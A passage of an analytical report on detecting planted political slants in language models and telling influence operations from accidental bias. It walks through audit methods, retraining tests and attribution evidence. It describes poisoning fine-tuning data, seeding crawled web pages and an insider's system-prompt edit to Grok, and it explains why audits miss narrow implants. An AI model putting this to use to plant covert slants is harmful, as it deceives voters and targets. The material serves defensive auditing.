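The headline figures from both companies don't show which side gets the better answers. If 5 per cent of pairs are uneven, the score is the same whether the left gets the better answer in all of them or in half. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so anyone can run the test and count how often each side gets the better answer in the uneven pairs.

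A slant on one topic also barely changes an average over many. Each of the 150 topics has nine pairs, so an implanted stance that made all nine uneven on a single topic would lower the overall score by 9 / 1,350, or 0.7 percentage points. Mythos 5.1 would go from 98.3 to 97.6 per cent and still look excellent. If the target was Senator Vale and no question mentioned her, the score would not change. These tests can show that a model is broadly fair to two political camps, but they cannot rule out implanted stances.

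Outside evaluations with other standards produce much worse figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Ninety per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because this rate combines all three, a fair answer with a poor source counts as a failure. The rate is therefore not a measure of bias and does not contradict scores of 95 per cent for even-handedness.

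Users can also rate a model's answers for slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. User ratings avoid relying on models to grade other models, and they reveal slants in tone that a company's own rules may not cover. But users can only judge what they notice, so an answer that leaves out a fact they don't know will seem fair to them.

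### Combining the methods

The methods fail in different cases, so an auditor can use one where another fails. A sensible order is to start with broad checks that take little effort, then examine whatever stands out more closely.

The first round would compare the model's answers about different subjects. The auditor asks the same questions about a long list of politicians, companies and causes, rates the stance of each answer and looks for names whose ratings differ from those of similar names. Local candidates and little-known organisations belong on the list, because a small amount of biased text can shift a model's stance most when the training data contains little else about the subject.

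In the second round, the auditor would ask several peer models, preferably from different countries and developers, about the names that stood out. RAVEN's comparison is useful here, with a few changes. Grouping answers by stance instead of by exact claim would catch hostility that takes varied forms. Spreading the samples over 20 wordings of a question would reveal more than taking six replies to one wording. A fixed outside reference, such as party positions or a checked set of facts, would help detect slants that the peers share.

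In the third round, the auditor can use paired requests, asking the model to defend Vale and to criticise her, then doing the same for a comparable senator. If the model criticises both senators well but defends only the other one well, the problem is specific to Vale. Paired requests can miss a default lean, so a good result here does not cancel a bad one from an earlier round.

The second and third rounds should use new questions, because a long list produces many false alarms. Suppose one name in a list of 1,000 has an implanted stance, and the first round catches 90 per cent of implants but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other names. It will flag about ten harmless names and probably the real one. If chance caused those false alarms, a second round with the same error rate would clear nearly all of them.

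Auditors need a blind trial to learn the actual error rates. One team would implant stances in some copies of a model and leave others alone. A second team would then search all the copies without knowing the targets or how many there were. Min and colleagues came closest to such a trial, but they knew the target.

Auditors should also test the product as people use it. Most audits start from an empty account, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) had 160 Americans ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off, just before the November midterms. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but an audit from a fresh account would have missed it. ChatGPT recommended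 a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which a count of open endorsements would not detect.

Retesting removes flukes, but not natural stances or those that a developer chose as policy. The model has a stable and unusual stance on each name that remains after all three rounds, and the auditor needs evidence other than the model's answers to learn where that stance came from.

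## Telling an influence operation from ordinary bias

Suppose a model remains unusually hostile to Senator Vale through all three rounds of an audit, and her campaign calls this an influence operation. An influence operation is a coordinated effort by an identifiable actor to change what an audience believes, usually while hiding its source. To support the charge, the campaign has to show six things:

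- somebody was behind the slant (actor)
- they meant to influence people through the model (intent)
- they could reach the model, its training data or its search results (access)
- the people involved worked to a common plan (coordination)
- they hid their part in it (concealment)
- what they did changed the answers (causal effect)

The audit has shown that the slant exists, which is where this work starts.

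### Actors, behaviour and content

Disinformation researchers faced the same problem on social media. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides a deceptive campaign into the actors who knowingly run it, the behaviour that makes a few people look like many, and the content they spread. Anyone can read the content, but the platforms hold most of the evidence about the actors and their behaviour.

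An influence operation's false content, its coordination and its operator can be discovered at very different times. In September 2014, Twitter accounts spread reports of a chemical accident in Louisiana, and officials soon recognised them as a hoax. The coordination between the accounts emerged later. Some years after that, the platforms and the US government confirmed that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, had run the accounts.

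A platform can also act on behaviour without judging the content. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because, it said, the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves.

For a language model, the content is the model's answers, the behaviour is whatever brought slanted text into the training data, system prompt or search results, and the actor is whoever arranged it. Like an online platform, the developer holds most of the evidence about the behaviour and the actor.

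Checking whether a model's answers are true is not enough to identify an influence operation. Pamment (2020), in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation*, separates misinformation, which is false content spread without intent to mislead, from disinformation, which people spread to deceive or for profit. Influence operations are a further category because they are coordinated and can use true information, for example by taking it out of context. Vale's opponents could plant only accurate stories about her failures. *The threat landscape*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), likewise defines foreign information manipulation by intentional and coordinated conduct, whether the actor is a state, a private group or a proxy.

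### Why the answers cannot settle it

Take two models. Vale's opponents slipped 100 hostile examples into the fine-tuning data of the first. The developer of the second bought a newspaper archive for its sports coverage and did not notice that the paper had campaigned against her. If both models end up with the same probability for every possible answer, then

P(answers | planted) / P(answers | accidental) = 1

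and no amount of questioning can tell the two histories apart. Real models would differ somewhat, but to use the difference, a tester would have to know how planted slants typically differ from accidental ones.

Asking the model who slanted it doesn't help, because the reply comes from the same weights. Its answers may contain a clue, such as a long phrase copied from a government script. This suggests that the script was in the training data, but it doesn't show who put it there or whether they intended to influence a language model.

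Min and colleagues therefore make no claim about intent when RAVEN flags a model. They say that distinguishing manipulation from harmless causes requires independent evidence, such as fine-tuning records or data lineage (the record of where training text came from and what was done to it before training).

### Finding an actor and an intent

NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) sorts evidence of who ran an operation into technical, behavioural and contextual types. It builds on earlier work by Pamment and Smith, who stress that some types are much harder to obtain than others. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) gives examples of technical evidence that platforms hold, including account creation dates, email addresses and IP addresses. In Vale's case, the equivalent would be the account that uploaded the hostile examples.

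Contextual evidence, such as the language and tone of the material, helps show who might benefit. It is weak by itself, since Vale's opponents benefit just as much from an accidental slant. Records tracing the hostile text to hundreds of unconnected writers would be evidence against a single actor.

Even professional investigators often can't tell who is behind an influence operation. According to a Social Science Research Council page on a report by the EU's diplomatic service, investigators attributed 29 per cent of documented incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. They didn't attribute the other 65 per cent to either country, partly because both work through covert networks that let them deny involvement.

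Internal documents are the best evidence of intent. An order to make the model hostile to Vale, or a work report on how its answers have changed, would show a purpose that the training examples alone do not. A record showing that the developer bought the archive for its sports pages would count against intent. Timing also helps somewhat. A batch of hostile examples added a month before an election is more suspicious than one added a year after it, but newspapers also write more about candidates before elections.

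Documents can mislead, however. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, so an investigator has to establish where a leak came from before relying on it. The operation also hired local people to do research for a sham institute, apparently without telling them about the Russian connection. Interviews with those employees would have found only good faith, because the intent lay with the people who assigned their work.

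### Access, coordination and concealment

An investigator can check fine-tuning records and logs of system prompt changes to see who had access to a model. For pretraining, they can look for memorised phrases, as Waight and colleagues did. The strongest evidence against access is an earlier version of the model that already had the slant and whose training finished before the suspect text existed, since that text can't be the cause.

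A shared script is good evidence of coordination, and so are payments from one account to many supposedly independent writers. Similar content is much weaker evidence. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese operation had posted the same images as accounts in another, but judged that this wasn't enough to prove a connection. EUvsDisinfo similarly distinguishes outlets that can be tied to a state through public affiliation and financial records from outlets that consistently follow the state's line but can't necessarily be attributed to it. If Vale's critics wrote their articles at different times, in their own words and with no common funding, they may simply agree with one another.

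False names and undisclosed payments show concealment. A party that publishes a chatbot labelled as hostile to Vale is being open, so it is campaigning in the ordinary way. Secrecy alone proves little, because most developers keep their training data secret for commercial reasons. François also points out that anonymity protects vulnerable people who want to take part in public debate, so an anonymous author is not necessarily part of an influence operation.

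### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct causal test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples. A developer would train three copies in the same way: one on all the data, one without the suspect examples, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. If hostility to Vale is lower only in the second copy, the suspect examples caused it. The developer would need to train each version several times, since training involves chance. Min and colleagues used a "null" adapter, trained on shuffled data, for a similar purpose in their laboratory.

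If the slant remains after the suspect examples are removed, those examples are less likely to be its cause. They can't be fully ruled out, though, because reworded copies may remain elsewhere in the data.

This test is practical for fine-tuning, which can take just hours, but far too expensive for most investigations of pretraining. Waight and colleagues therefore gave extra training to a small model. The test is easy for web search or a system prompt, because the developer can remove the page or the instruction and ask again.

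### How much a flag is worth

As with the auditor's list of 1,000 names, most flags are false alarms when implants are rare. Suppose 1 model-topic pair in 1,000 (one model's answers on one topic) has an implant. An audit detects 90 per cent of implants and wrongly flags 0.8 per cent of the other pairs. All three numbers are invented for the example. Bayes' rule then gives

P(implant | flag) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.008) ≈ 0.10

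Of 100,000 pairs, 100 would contain an implant, and the audit would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 799 of the 99,900 pairs without one, so only 90 of the 889 flags, about 10 per cent, would be correct.

The chance that a flagged pair has an implant depends heavily on how common implants are, which nobody knows. If 1 pair in 100 had an implant, the chance would be 53 per cent, and if 1 in 10,000 did, it would be 1 per cent.

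The false-flag rate of 0.8 per cent may also be too low for whole topics. It matches the share of flags in RAVEN's main audit, which counted individual questions. Those flags covered nine of the 12 topics, so at least nine of the 60 combinations of model and topic, or 15 per cent, had a flag. If none of those models had an implant and an auditor flagged a topic whenever any single question was flagged, the chance that a flagged topic had an implant would drop from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. To keep the false-flag rate for topics near 0.8 per cent, an auditor would have to require several flagged questions on each topic.

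Repeating the audit helps only somewhat, because it would flag stable natural stances again. Suppose such stances account for half of the 799 false flags and chance accounts for the rest. A second audit would again flag 81 of the 90 implants, along with about 400 natural stances and 3 chance results. The probability that a repeated flag indicates an implant would rise only to about 17 per cent.

Evidence about the training data can distinguish implanted slant from ordinary bias much better. Suppose the auditor gets the fine-tuning records for all 889 flagged pairs and looks for a block of uniformly hostile examples. Such a block turns up in 60 per cent of the implanted models and in 5 per cent of the others, where somebody chose the data carelessly. The auditor then looks for an order to plant the examples and finds one for 20 per cent of the implants with a hostile block. A forgery or a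 misreading produces an apparent order in 1 in 1,000 of the innocent cases.

| What the auditor has found | Implants | Other cases | Chance of an implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag | 90 | 799 | 10% |
| A flag and a hostile block | 54 | 40 | 57% |
| A flag, but no hostile block in the records | 36 | 759 | 4.5% |
| A flag, a hostile block and an apparent order | 10.8 | 0.04 | 99.6% |
| A flag and a hostile block, but no order | 43.2 | 40 | 52% |

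Failing to find an order hardly matters, because most implants in the example leave none behind. Finding one almost settles the question.

Retraining without the hostile block would leave the chance that it was planted at close to 57 per cent. The slant should disappear whether somebody planted the block or included it by mistake, so the test can show that the block caused the slant but not whether anyone intended it.

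The 99.6 per cent is only the chance that someone implanted the slant, and an implant isn't necessarily an influence operation. The slant could have been ordered by a developer who announced the policy publicly, or by researchers running an experiment.

### A Russian operation that used ChatGPT for writing

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an operation with strong evidence for several of the six elements but no sign of a slanted model. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. Their operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its "sovereignty index" of countries flattered Russia, and its reports attacked Western governments.

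The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts linking to the institute's articles and to draft replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform. One operator also wrote German posts against Ukraine, the EU and the German government for a Telegram channel. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at readers in Germany, France, the United States, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of their activity.

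OpenAI had unusually good evidence of concealment because it could read the prompts. The operators wrote in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their origin. They also used VPNs, services that hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia.

Outsiders could have found some of the other evidence themselves. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", a Slavic word that a German or English writer would be unlikely to choose. Fortune's report on the bans, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), also highlights the use of real researchers' names.

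Even so, OpenAI did not name the people or organisation in charge. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but typical social media posts got few views.

The operators had the access of ordinary users. They didn't change ChatGPT's weights, training data or system prompt, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that other users got different answers. OpenAI also says its models did not write the articles on the website. Using ChatGPT to write text doesn't give propagandists control over what it tells other people, so a headline about Russian propagandists using it doesn't show that the chatbot itself has become slanted.

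The website could still influence chatbots later if their search tools found it, and the copied academic work might help it pass for a reliable source. OpenAI's report does not cover that possibility. To test it, someone would have to ask several chatbots about the sovereignty index and check which pages they cite.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations. One was the Latin American operation with the sham institute. In the other, people in Iran used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, according to Antoniuk. ChatGPT again served as a writing tool, used to polish articles, pitch them to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI had the prompts but could not identify who was responsible for the Iranian operation.

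### Five cases compared

The table applies the six elements to this case and four that differ from it.

| Case | Actor and intent | Access | Coordination and concealment | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory implant by Min and colleagues | Known researchers with a stated purpose | Full control of fine-tuning | Joint work, published openly | Shown with control models |
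| Chinese state media | Known government; no shown intent towards models | Open web text that developers collect | Coordinated scripts, often without a visible source | Shown in a small model, inferred in commercial ones |
| Pravda network | Moscow-based group; apparent intent | Web pages open to crawlers and search tools | Coordinated sites that pass on state media content | Disputed |
| Grok's South Africa replies | An unnamed insider; purpose unknown | Direct change to the system prompt | No coordination shown; a change that bypassed company rules | Acknowledged by xAI |
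| Burke Institute | Unnamed operators in Russia; clear intent to influence readers | Ordinary user accounts | Both shown | None shown |

Strong evidence for some elements of an influence operation can't make up for a missing one. The laboratory implant has the best evidence of cause and intent, but it isn't an influence operation because the researchers published what they did and had no audience to deceive.

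Chinese state media are the hardest case to classify. The government coordinates the text and intends it to persuade people, but Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on language models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The text is part of an influence operation aimed at newspaper readers, with a side effect on chatbots. That effect could become intentional, since governments now know about it.

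The dispute over the Pravda network covers intent as well as effect. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, who wrote that state-backed outlets often have "the primary purpose of infecting the AI models". The methods Sadeghi describes, imitating real news sites and writing for search engines, would also suit an operation aimed at human readers. An internal plan that mentions chatbots would be much better evidence that the main purpose was to influence AI models.

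Grok is the reverse case. The cause is known to be a change to its prompt, but without knowing who made the change and why, outsiders can't tell whether it was part of a political campaign or one employee's impulse.

### Whether intent matters if readers are affected alike

A hostile answer about Vale affects voters in the same way whether her opponents planted it or a developer overlooked it. One can therefore argue that auditors should measure the slant and its effects without investigating motives. Pamment accepts that false information can do harm even when nobody means to mislead. Proof of intent is also rare, so a developer who waits for it will leave many slanted answers in place.

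Waight and colleagues strengthen this argument with their concern about "laundering", in which a model repeats a government's message as if it were neutral information. Readers can't discount the message for its source because they can't tell where it came from. This is equally true whether someone hid the source on purpose, as in a covert operation, or the model learned from state newspapers and nobody set out to hide the source from chatbot users.

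The argument for considering intent is that it affects how people should respond when they find a slant. Pamment argues that individuals and states have a right to express views that are false or impossible to verify, and that lawmakers should weigh this right against the harm. The free-speech objection to intervention is weaker when someone deliberately deceives. A rule based only on effects could treat a health agency, a church and a foreign intelligence service alike if each had published enough text to shift a model's answers.

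Intent also helps to predict what will happen next. Deliberate manipulators adapt to whatever the platforms detect, which is why François describes the contest with them as a cat-and-mouse game. If a newspaper archive slanted a model by accident, nobody will reword it to get past a new filter. Manipulators can also choose a little-known candidate and the last week of a campaign, when a slant is likely to do the most damage. So the total harm from deliberate and accidental slants may differ, even if both have the same effect on each reader they reach.

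The two sides are partly answering different questions. Correcting a model's answer requires only evidence that it is slanted, whatever the motive. Banning a publisher, imposing sanctions or accusing a government also requires evidence of an actor and an intent, because a mistake would punish people for what they wrote in good faith.

The effects-only argument is wrong to dismiss the cause along with the motive. Waight and colleagues note that companies could remove the gap between Chinese and English answers by translating every question internally. That would leave the influence of state media in place. A developer who finds the slant against Vale should correct the answers at once, then trace the examples that produced it, and call it an influence operation only if that leads to somebody who planted them.
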